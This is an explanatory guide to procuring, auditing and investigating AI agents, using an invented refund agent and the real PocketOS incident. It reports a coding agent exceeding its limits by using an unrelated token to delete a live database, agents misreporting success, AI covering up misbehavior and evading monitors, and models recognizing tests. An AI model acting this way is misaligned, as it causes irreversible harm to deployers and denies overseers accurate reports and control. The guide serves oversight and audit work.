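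A small test is more useful for rejecting a bad agent than for ranking two decent ones. One supplier's agent might wrongly pay eight of the 200 requests and another's 14, but a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in five even if the two agents were equally good. The retailer could run more cases or choose on another basis, such as which platform keeps better logs.

If the supplier does the testing instead, Vought requires results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable. A small buyer can ask for the same with little effort. A supplier that reports "99% accuracy" should be able to produce the test cases, the scoring rules and the failures.

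### Contract rules for public buyers

Tests before purchase only show how the agent performed at the time, so the contract has to cover later changes. M-25-22 requires federal contracts to give agencies regular opportunities to evaluate a product. It also encourages agencies to have suppliers meet performance standards before installing a new version, or restore the old version if the new one falls short.

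The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, issued an AI contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that took effect on 19 October 2026. It is a "class deviation", a policy that applies ahead of formal rulemaking. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases of large language models and products built on them, and expressly includes an "agentic system". It overrides conflicting terms of service. Where compliance depends on how the customer sets up the product, the supplier must provide guidance and documentation, which are often lacking on platforms where customers configure their own agents.

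| Rules | What the supplier must document or provide | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-22 | Its testing procedures; access for evaluation; information for the impact assessment of high-impact uses | Not mentioned |
| GSA clause | Harmful model changes; summaries of recorded actions; documents for a replacement model | Named in the scope |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Technical documentation, instructions for use, logs and risk management | No separate terms |
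| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Access for testing, which the buying department must secure | No separate terms |

The provision most specific to agents in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) requires the supplier to provide a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate actions, its sources, the choice of model for each step and any access by human reviewers. The clause states that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", and it covers only what the system records. A buyer should therefore follow Zava's advice and retrieve one summary during a trial to see what is missing.

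Under one of the clause's two rules for model changes, the supplier must notify the government within seven calendar days if a change materially weakens guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Zava points out that the seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. If the refund agent's contract had such a clause and the supplier took three weeks to identify a change, the retailer might not hear about it until four weeks after it happened. At the invented error rates, the retailer would have paid about 46 extra wrong refunds by then.

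For a planned replacement, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to let the customer use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The supplier's duty is weaker when another company controls the model. It then has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the new model once it is available. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, giving 61 days' notice. A platform that used all five business days would leave its customers about 54 days. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on the same day, so a customer that relied on them would have had to rebuild its tests before trying a new model.

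GSA also changed how it divides responsibility. Its June draft applied to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain, including companies with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final clause drops those roles, makes the main contractor responsible and extends duties to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

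That is a reasonable rule for protecting data but a poor one for documenting behavior. If a platform runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer never receives the customer's data and probably owes nothing under the clause. But the developer may be the only company that knows how the model was trained to respond to hidden instructions.

The EU's model clauses follow the AI Act more closely. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others, both voluntary. The full version turns many of the Act's duties into promises to the buyer. The buyer would receive technical documentation that the Act reserves mainly for the authorities, along with audit rights and help with explaining individual decisions. The clauses leave payment, acceptance and liability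 to the rest of the contract.

Under a Canadian directive, a government department that uses proprietary software to make or support administrative decisions must keep the right to access and test that software for an audit, investigation or court case. The directive would cover an agent that decides benefit claims, whether or not anyone calls it an agent, because it makes administrative decisions.

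### Terms for the refund agent

A private buyer has to negotiate all of this. The terms below are invented examples, and each should be assigned to the company that can carry it out.

| Term | What the retailer could ask for | Who can promise it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Issuing refunds of up to €500 through the payment function | Platform provider, within the model developer's usage policy |
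| Model changes | 30 days' notice, with access to both versions | Platform provider, as far as the developer's own notice allows |
| Access to logs | Every tool call and approval, with the model version, for a year | Platform provider; payment company for transactions |
| Help after incidents | Preserve the logs the same day; give a first explanation within five days | Each company for its own part |
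| Audit rights | Tests on the live configuration; access to outside audit reports | Platform provider |
| Warranty | The platform holds every refund above €100 until an employee approves it | Platform provider |
| Indemnity | The platform pays third-party claims that result if the hold fails | Platform provider |
| Liability cap | A higher cap for failed holds and lost logs | Platform provider |

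A warranty is a promise about the product, and the customer can claim damages if it proves false. An indemnity is a promise to cover a loss, usually one arising from a third party's claim. A platform provider can warrant that its software holds any payment above €100, because it controls that software completely and the retailer can test it. A sensible provider wouldn't warrant that the agent never makes a mistake, because the provider doesn't write the refund policy and can't fully predict the model.

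The liability cap limits how much a customer can recover if the vendor breaks these promises. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms both capped liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Both companies offered to defend customers against certain intellectual-property claims, and neither promised that the model's output would be correct. The two sets of terms were so similar that a customer worried about wrong refunds would have gained little by switching.

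Suppose the invented platform has the same cap. The retailer pays €500 a month, so it can recover at most €6,000. If the hold fails one night and the agent pays 30 improper refunds of €300, the retailer loses €9,000 and bears at least €3,000 of it, even if the platform provider admits fault. An uncapped promise would be unrealistic at that price, because one bad night could cost the platform years of fees. A separate cap of, say, €30,000 for failures of the payment hold would be a fairer compromise. Even the US government accepts some limits. Will reports that when the government terminates a contract for cause, GSA capped the supplier's liability for the cost of removing its system at 25% of the affected order.

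### Buyers with little bargaining power

A small retailer may never get to have this negotiation. It clicks to accept the platform's standard terms and has only the model's public system card to rely on. The platform provider may be in the same position with the model developer, and it can't promise 60 days' notice if it gets only 30 from the developer.

Zava suggests that private companies copy the structure of the GSA clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. The most realistic requests are for things that take the supplier little effort, such as a sample log, email notice of model changes and permission to run tests. Small buyers could also make joint requests through a trade association, so that the supplier answers only once. Regulators could require platforms to give every customer the same basic documents, which would help buyers who never ask. If none of this works,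 the retailer can reduce what it needs to know by giving the agent less power. For example, it can accept much weaker evidence about an agent that only drafts refunds for employees to issue.

Some evidence suggests that customers' demands influence what suppliers produce. No general law requires SOC 2, yet most products in the AI Agent Index document compliance with it or similar standards, probably because business customers ask for it. Few customers have asked for a refund agent's failure rate. The comparison is only suggestive, since a security report is also easier to standardize and less embarrassing to share than a list of an agent's mistakes.

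The GSA clause is a more direct test, but it has been in force for less than seven weeks. So far it mainly shows how much suppliers can influence a very large buyer. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the June draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). That draft already contained concessions, such as exempting trade secrets from the documentation duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The final version added more concessions. Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice, as Will reported in *'Hallelujah'* (2026).

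If the clause works, private customers may also benefit. A platform that builds a way to export an agent's recorded actions for the government could offer the same feature to a retailer at little extra cost. As agencies sign contracts that include the clause, it should become clearer whether suppliers will offer the feature to private customers or keep it for government ones.

### Accepting the product

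The retailer should set the pass mark before the final test, or it will be tempted to accept whatever result it gets. In the invented case, the contract might allow at most four wrong refunds in the 200 held-back requests and no payments that break a limit. If the agent fails, the platform provider has 30 days to fix its part, after which the retailer can leave without paying. It would be unfair for the retailer to reject the platform over failures caused by the retailer's own ambiguous refund policy, so the two companies should examine the failures together before deciding who has to act.

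This test has to use the finished configuration, because a separate demonstration version may behave differently. The GSA clause lets the government run automated tests on the product as deployed for its users, and Zava would try this during the trial. The retailer could request refunds of €100, €100.01, €500 and €500.01. The agent should pay the first itself, hold the next two for an employee and be unable to pay the fourth. The retailer should then pause the agent, confirm that payments stop, and check that all four requests are in the log.

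The head of customer service and the head of risk can then sign the authorization record, with the test report, the exported settings and the model version attached. The platform provider should confirm in writing that the export matches the live system. For the first month the retailer might set the automatic limit to zero and have employees approve every refund. This delays the savings, but it produces several thousand real decisions to compare with the test results before the agent pays anyone on its own.

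## Checking an agent against its documentation

An authorization record that was accurate when the managers signed it can be wrong a few months later. Suppose a supervisor at the invented retailer raises the refund agent's approval threshold from €100 to €200 for the weekend of a product recall and forgets to lower it. The record still requires an employee's approval above €100, so anyone who reads only the record will think the agent is more restricted than it is.

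An audit catches this by comparing the documents with the live configuration and the agent's actions. Mavračić calls a similar workflow "Declare-Do-Audit". The auditor needs the documents, the configuration and the actions because an unapproved refund can have different causes. The entries below are invented.

| Record | Live setting | Activity log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above €100 | Hold above €100 | A €140 refund without approval | The hold failed, and the platform provider has to find out why |
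| Approval above €100 | Hold above €200 | A €140 refund without approval | The hold worked, but the retailer set it wrongly |
| Approval above €100 | Hold above €200 | No refunds above €100 | No harm yet, but the retailer should correct the setting |
| Approval above €100 | Hold above €100 | An approval for every refund above €100 | All three agree |

Even in the last case, the auditor knows only that the retailer follows its own rules. A €100 threshold may be too high, and the record still has no daily total.

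### Listing the agents

The auditor first needs the inventory that the practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study asked for, showing who owns each agent, where it runs and whether it is still active. The platform's list is a good start, but it omits agents built elsewhere. The auditor can find some of those by checking the access keys in the payment and order systems, the apps employees have connected to their work accounts, and software invoices. Agents that use an employee's login are the hardest to find, because other systems record their actions as the employee's.

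Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Elsayed and Jones's interviews are a reason for companies to look for agents missing from their inventories and agents with excess access, but they don't measure how common either problem is.

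A company can estimate how many agents it has by searching in two ways. Suppose a company finds 40 agents in its platforms' lists and 30 through its access keys, with 24 appearing in both. The lists contain 80% of the agents found through the keys, so they probably contain about 80% of all agents. That implies a total of about 50, of which the two searches found 46. The calculation assumes the searches are independent, but both would probably miss an agent that an employee runs from a personal account, so the true total may well be higher.

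The auditor then matches each agent to an owner and an authorization record. The auditor should ask the owner what the agent does and how to stop it, because the person named on a form may have left or may not know that they own the agent. If nobody claims an agent, the company should restrict it quickly, but switching it off without notice could interrupt work that somebody depends on.

### Comparing access rights

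The auditor compares the access listed in each agent's record with the access the agent has. The best evidence comes from the systems the agent can reach, because the platform's settings may not show everything an access key permits. Suppose the refund agent's key also allows payments to new bank accounts. The agent has no tool for such payments, so its log looks normal, but anyone who steals the key or adds the tool could make them. The payment company should replace the key with one that doesn't allow these payments.

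A record that lists access the agent doesn't have is less dangerous than one that omits access it does have, but it suggests that nobody has kept the record up to date. The auditor should also look for permitted access that the agent hasn't used since the last audit. The agent may need some of it only at certain times of year, such as Christmas, but the owner should be able to explain why the agent keeps it.

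An agent can also reach systems through other agents. If the refund agent can call another agent that edits customers' bank details, the auditor should check whether the second agent would accept a request from the refund agent to edit them. The rule that limits a called agent to permissions both agents hold should prevent this, if the software applies the rule.

### What the activity log has to contain

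The auditor can reconstruct what an agent did only if the log contains more than the agent's MCP requests. The log for the hypothetical refund agent would need at least these entries.

| Entry | Example from the invented log | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Agent 1.0 and the exact model version | Whether the test results still apply |
| Instructions in force | A fingerprint of the full prompt | Whether anyone has changed the prompt |
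| Identity and permissions | The agent's own account and its access at that moment | Whether it used an employee's login or had extra access |
| Tool calls | A refund of €140, the order number and the payment system's reply | Whether the payment matches the order and what the agent told the customer |
| Approvals | The employee, the time and the information on the screen | Whether the employee had enough information to decide |

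A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text. Changing even one word of the text changes the code. If the platform provider keeps its standard prompt secret, the retailer can use a fingerprint to tell when the prompt has changed. To learn what changed, the auditor would still need the provider to keep the old versions.

Elsayed and Jones also report that practitioners often value "decision traces", which include the model's written reasoning, more than ordinary logs. A trace may help explain why the agent refused a refund. But the written reasoning may not be the real cause of the decision, so the tool calls and replies are better evidence of what happened.

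The log must include the payment system's reply because agents can misreport their own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real transcripts from coding agents for two kinds of misbehavior, one of which is overselling success, including misleading and false statements. If the refund agent tells a customer "I've sent your money" after the payment failed, a log of the conversation alone would not show the failure.

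The agent should not be able to edit its own log. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems could cover up their misbehavior and urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' activity as critical to security. METR staff also tested internal agent monitoring in separate three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, the second with an employee of Redwood Research, and found new vulnerabilities in both companies' systems. These were expert attacks on internal systems, so they don't show how often ordinary logs fail. The refund agent can't change the payment company's records, so they provide a second account of each payment.

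### Privacy, cost and retention

A log detailed enough for an audit also contains a lot of personal information. A customer might mention an illness when returning a mattress, and the approval times show how fast each employee works. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The invented retailer could keep tool calls and approvals for a year but delete the text of the chats sooner, and let only a few people read them. The auditor could then check old payments but not whether the agent had misunderstood the customer.

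Text is cheap to store, but other records can be expensive. If a computer-use agent saves 200 half-megabyte screenshots per task, 4,000 tasks a month produce 400 gigabytes. Keeping only the screenshots taken just before and after actions with serious effects would save most of that space, but the auditor might then have no record of the page that misled the agent.

The retention period also has to fit the audit schedule. Mavračić's software rejects a Policy Card if the logs would expire before the next review. The retailer reviews its refund agent every six months, so if it deleted chats after 90 days, about half would be gone before each review. Keeping them for six months would leave no room for a late review. Eight months would be safer, but the retailer would have to justify keeping them for the extra two.

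### Sampling the log and testing the limits

The hypothetical refund agent handles 4,000 requests a month, or 24,000 between reviews. A program can compare every payment with the limits and approvals in the record. It can also add up the refunds for each order, which would reveal a large refund that the agent had split to avoid approval.

A person has to judge whether the agent understood the customer and applied the policy correctly, so the auditor reads a sample. If the agent mishandles 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. If it mishandles one in 1,000, the chance is 26%. At five minutes each, reading 300 conversations takes 25 hours, or €500 at €20 an hour. The auditor can add a second sample of suspicious cases, such as refunds just below €100 or approvals that took two seconds. This sample will probably contain more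 mistakes, but the auditor can't use it to estimate the overall error rate.

Some failures won't appear in the log because nobody has triggered them yet. The auditor should repeat the acceptance tests just below and above each limit, and also test actions the record prohibits. For example, the auditor could ask the agent to change an order, or have the complaints agent request €300 to see whether the refund agent still waits for an employee. Models may recognize such tests, which Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists among the main limitations of testing only a finished model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use and adversarial audits, and explains the shortcomings of each.

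The last step is to report every difference with its evidence, its effect and the person who has to fix it. An invented finding might read:

> The record requires an employee's approval for refunds above €100. On 14 March a supervisor raised the platform's threshold to €200 and did not restore it. The agent then paid 31 refunds of between €100 and €200, worth €4,300 in total, without approval. The head of customer service must restore the threshold today and check the 31 refunds by Friday.

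The retailer could also remove the difference by changing the record to €200. That might be reasonable if all 31 refunds were correct, but the head of risk should approve the change as a new decision, so that the retailer isn't simply rewriting its rules to match what the agent did.

### How documents go out of date

Mavračić calls the gap between documented rules and live settings "policy drift". The forgotten threshold is a simple case because somebody changed a setting. An agent can also change without anyone at the deployer modifying it.

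An agent can gain a new tool through an existing connection. If the payment company adds a function for changing a customer's bank details to its MCP service, the refund agent may have access to it the next day, unless the platform allows only tools that the retailer has approved. The retailer's human-readable agent card would still list two tools. If the agent runs under an employee's login and that employee is promoted and given access to the payroll, the agent gets that access too.

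Changes to an agent's instructions are harder to spot because its tools and access rights stay the same. A manager might add "be generous with regular customers" before Christmas, which contradicts the documented ban on goodwill payments. A model update can also make the test results obsolete.

Mavračić argues that version numbers and automatic validation prevent silent drift. They make it easier to see who changed a card and when, but a validator that reads only the card can't detect a change on the platform.

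A better safeguard is to compare the live system with the approved version every day. For the refund agent, a small program could check the prompt's fingerprint, the list of tools, the access rights, the limits and the model version, and alert the owner to any difference. The platform would have to give the program access to all five. The program would find the forgotten threshold the next morning instead of at the six-monthly review, but someone would still have to decide whether each change was acceptable.

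### Standards to audit against

The deployer's own record is the most specific standard for an audit, but the company being audited wrote it. Published standards, though more general, can help an auditor judge whether that record is adequate.

The US standards agency, NIST, has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mavračić points out that this framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act specify what information should exist, but not a machine-readable form that software could use to verify it. The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2026, adapts NIST's framework to agents. An auditor can use the profile to find missing practices, but not to determine the right threshold for a refund.

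NIST's work on agents includes a series of blog posts on identity, authentication and authorization. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, argues for a strong identity foundation for agents, and Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, discusses how to design the systems that manage those identities. This matters for audits because a log is much less useful if the auditor can't tell which agent acted. However, a company can't be certified against these posts because they are not a standard.

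In October, NIST published more concrete guidance with two other US agencies, NSA and CISA. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, including validating and securing monitors and retaining evidence. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to deployers of such agents. A retailer could use the practices on evidence, though most of the document is for companies with much more powerful systems.

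The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been developing standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard can presume that they meet the requirements it covers. Such standards would eventually give the auditor of the invented hiring agent firmer criteria, but the refund agent isn't high-risk, so its auditor will still depend mostly on the retailer's record and contracts.

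### What outside assessors need

An auditor with full access to the retailer's systems still can't check what the model developer claims about its model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that public documents can't solve this problem, because some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results.

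Two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report were conducted under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report, under terms agreed before the October announcement, and the reviewers could not compare the report with the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

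Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Greater access may not explain that disagreement, because the reviews cover different sections. Greater access does make disagreement easier, since a reviewer who has only the company's report can find contradictions in it but not facts it omits.

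The terms of publication had also improved. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but under the approach to transparency METR set out in October, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can then judge how much to trust the conclusions. METR has also published a proposal for better informing the public about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

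Other researchers want such access to become routine. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessors would examine the alignment of developers' models, how developers monitor the agents they use internally, and what those agents are permitted to do. The checks on permissions and monitoring resemble the retailer's audit, but the assessors would look for much more serious failures.

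OpenAI's first agreements are more limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception. This could help readers of system cards, who otherwise have to trust that the tests are good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements with Transluce and three other assessors but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

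Access is of limited use if a developer's claims are too vague to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that developers don't yet make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control. Cotra is right that an audit can't make up for the lack of settled methods, but assessors can already check narrower claims, such as whether a monitor covers every agent or whether an agent lacks access to a certain system.

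The invented retailer's auditor could ask the platform provider for a modest version of the same access: a read-only view of the live settings, the standard prompt under a confidentiality agreement, and complete logs for 50 conversations. The auditor should choose the conversations, because the provider could leave out failures. If the provider withholds any of this, the audit report should state what is missing and which conclusions depend on it.

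## Using documentation after an incident

Suppose the fictional retailer's refund agent passes its audit. A month later, it pays 240 refunds of €95 each in one night, €22,800 in total, to customers who bought the same lamp and never returned it. Each refund is below the €100 that the agent may pay without approval, so the platform holds none of them and nobody gets an alert. The head of customer service finds out at 8 a.m. and has to stop the losses, find the cause and work out which company has to change something.

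### The order of the response

The retailer can complete few of the steps alone.

| Step | Who can do it for the invented refund agent | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Retailer, if the platform has a pause button | Otherwise, help from the platform provider |
| 2. Withdraw its access | Payment company cancels the key; retailer closes the agent's account in the order database | The retailer's list of every key the agent could reach |
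| 3. Preserve evidence | Each company, for its own logs and settings | A request from the retailer the same day, with the exact period |
| 4. Reconstruct events | Retailer | Tool calls and prompts from the platform; transactions from the payment company |
| 5. Find the causes | Retailer leads; each supplier examines its own part | Version numbers, change logs and a way to rerun the requests |
| 6. Notify | Retailer tells the people affected and any authority; suppliers warn their other customers | Facts from each company before the deadline |
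| 7. Repair | Payment company reverses payments where it can; whoever controls the faulty part fixes it | The findings on the causes |
| 8. Amend the documents | Each company, for its own | Written confirmation of each change |

The retailer should pause the agent without deleting it. Deletion might also erase the agent's settings and logs, and rewriting the prompt before saving a copy destroys evidence of the agent's instructions. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider investigating a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The refund agent isn't high-risk, but the retailer would still be wise to save the prompt, settings and logs before changing any of them.

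Some evidence is deleted automatically. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no storage. A retailer that noticed the missing money after five weeks might find that the model developer no longer had its copy.

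The steps also overlap. Legal deadlines often run from when a company learns of an incident, so it may have to send the first notice before anyone knows the cause. In that notice, the company can report what happened, when, and what it has stopped, and it can send the explanation later.

Repair often depends on a supplier. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a blog post by alexeyondata, describes how a coding agent wiped the live systems of an online course platform in February 2026, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots. AWS helped restore the database in about 24 hours, but only after the blogger upgraded to a support plan that adds 10% to the bill. A company should find out in advance what emergency help costs.

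### Tracing an action to an agent

The payment company's records show that somebody used a particular key to send 240 refunds. An investigator then has to identify the agent that used the key, the version that was running, and the company or person behind it.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers for this purpose, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggested an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session, with information attached for anyone who deals with that instance. The paper compares this to aircraft, where an identifier picks out one particular Boeing 747 and leads to information about others of the same type. For the refund agent, each conversation would have a number linked to the agent's version and owner.

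Agents still have no universal identifier of this kind, so investigators have to combine several partial ones. The simplest is a separate credential for each agent. If the refund agent has its own key, the payment company can tell the agent's refunds from an employee's. But a key identifies an account, so anyone who stole the key would appear in the log as the agent.

Signed web requests help trace an agent that visits another company's site. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests with OpenAI's private key, so a shop that receives a suspicious order can prove that the request came from OpenAI's service. The signature doesn't identify the user who asked for the order, so OpenAI would have to match the request to an account in its own logs.

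Neither a key nor a signature establishes which model version was running, so the investigator needs the platform's log for that.

### Three classes of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow their framework from aviation and other industries where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three classes. The framework doesn't cover which company has the information about each class, but on a business platform the companies in the last column would usually have it.

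| Class of cause | What it covers | Useful information | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | System documentation, change logs, logs from each component | Model developer; platform provider |
| Contextual factors | How somebody defined the task, the tools, the information the agent received | Users' requests, outside text, tool versions and errors | Deployer; tool supplier |
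| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The model's written reasoning, replies and actions | Platform provider; sometimes model developer |

The researchers use "cognitive" only as a label for observable mistakes and don't assume that an agent thinks like a person. In their example, a coding agent has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code (observation), fail to recognize that a subscription means recurring charges (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action execution).

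An incident usually has causes in more than one class. If an agent obeys a malicious web page and sends out private data, the page is a contextual factor and the missing filter is a system factor. A company can block the page or add the filter.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in every incident report from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. Each report should contain the exact model and system versions, links to published documents such as system cards, a description of the tools, and a redacted log. Companies should keep the full logs, a record of changes to each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the incident. For a serious incident, investigators may need access to the same model version to rerun the events.

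The aviation system that the framework draws on has separate levels for organizational influences and poor supervision, but the framework for agents has neither. This matters for deployers because an investigator has no obvious place to record that a manager approved an inadequate limit or that an owner ignored a warning. The investigator could list these as contextual factors, but might easily examine only the model and its tools.

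### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Four companies were involved, as in the invented refund case. Anthropic developed the model (Claude Opus 4.6), Anysphere built it into the coding agent Cursor, PocketOS deployed the agent, and Railway hosted the database. PocketOS and Railway both published detailed accounts, which disagree on some important points.

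In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access token, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains. A single request with it deleted the live data in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

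Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the token and the request and adds that Railway's own controls were inconsistent. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, although the old interface made them look unavailable. Crane's post came out before Railway recovered the data, and Crane later confirmed the recovery, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports.

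The incident has causes in all three of Ezell's classes. One system factor was that the agent's safety rules were only instructions. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through Railway is not a git command, so the rule didn't clearly cover it. The contextual factors were a powerful token that the agent could access and an interface that deleted data immediately. The cognitive error, by the agent's own description, was guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

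That description is weak evidence. Futurism points out that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's diagnosis of itself. A model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches what led to the action. The reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be more useful, though Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning isn't always faithful either.

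Crane and Railway also disagree about the token, and both could be partly right. Crane writes that customers could not restrict tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single environment, but that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token confined to the test environment should have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS wanted the token for managing domains, and most of the options Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. So a token for managing the live system's domains might still have been able to delete that system's data.

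The public record lacks much of what Ezell's framework calls for, including a complete log, the agent's reasoning from before the deletion, and a full copy of the instructions in force. It also doesn't show whether Cursor's settings let the agent run commands without approval, or whether Cursor's safeguards checked the request. Neither Anysphere nor Anthropic seems to have published an account comparable to Railway's. Railway could trace the request to a PocketOS token, but its system treated the request like one from any automated script, so evidence linking it to Cursor and Claude has to come from PocketOS's side.

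Ezell and colleagues explain that public incident databases can help count incidents but rarely establish why one happened, because they depend on news articles and voluntary reports. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the loss of all backups, which is what Crane believed at first.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. An authorization record confining PocketOS's agent to the test environment would have looked reassuring even though the agent could read a file containing the token. An auditor would have had to search for every credential the agent could reach, including those nobody meant it to use. Withdrawing access after an incident requires the same search.

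### The 240 refunds

In the invented case, the platform's log shows 240 conversations between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., each containing almost the same text, which imitates a courier's receipt. Somebody had posted the text online, saying it would get a refund on the lamp, and the agent accepted it as proof that the lamp had been returned. The payment company's records match the log. The money went to the cards customers had used for their orders, so no outsider lost anything.

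The fake receipt is a contextual factor, and accepting it was an error of understanding. These explain why the agent wrongly paid the first refund, but not why it could pay another 239.

The authorization record shows the gap. Section C limits each refund but not the total for a day. Section D names a technical control for each limit in Section C, so it has none for a daily total either. The agent card doesn't reveal the problem, because "pays small refunds" is still accurate, and the model's system card couldn't contain the retailer's limits. An investigator who only compared the log with the record would correctly conclude that the agent had followed the rules. But the rules were inadequate, and the two managers who signed the record had approved them.

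Suppose the agent normally pays about 100 refunds a day, worth €5,000, and never more than 12 in an hour. A daily limit of €8,000 would have stopped it that night after 84 lamp refunds, worth €7,980. A rule that paused the agent after 20 refunds in an hour would have stopped it at €1,900. The hourly rule would have saved more money, although the daily limit is the more obvious omission. The retailer should have both, because a patient fraudster could stay below 20 refunds an hour.

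Who has to fix what depends on facts that the record doesn't contain.

| What the investigator learns | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The platform offered a daily total and the retailer left it blank | Exported settings; the platform's manual | The retailer failed to use a control it had |
| The platform offered no daily total | The platform's list of settings; the retailer's questions before purchase | The product lacked a control, but the retailer could have noticed and asked the payment company to cap the key |
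| A model update changed the agent's behavior | Model versions in the log; the same messages run on both versions | The update made the agent easier to fool, and the missing total let the loss grow |

In the first case, the platform provider still bears some of the blame. If most customers leave the setting blank, it should consider adding a default. In the second, the provider's responsibility depends largely on its sales documents. A provider that advertised "complete spending controls" would bear more responsibility than one that listed exactly which limits it offered.

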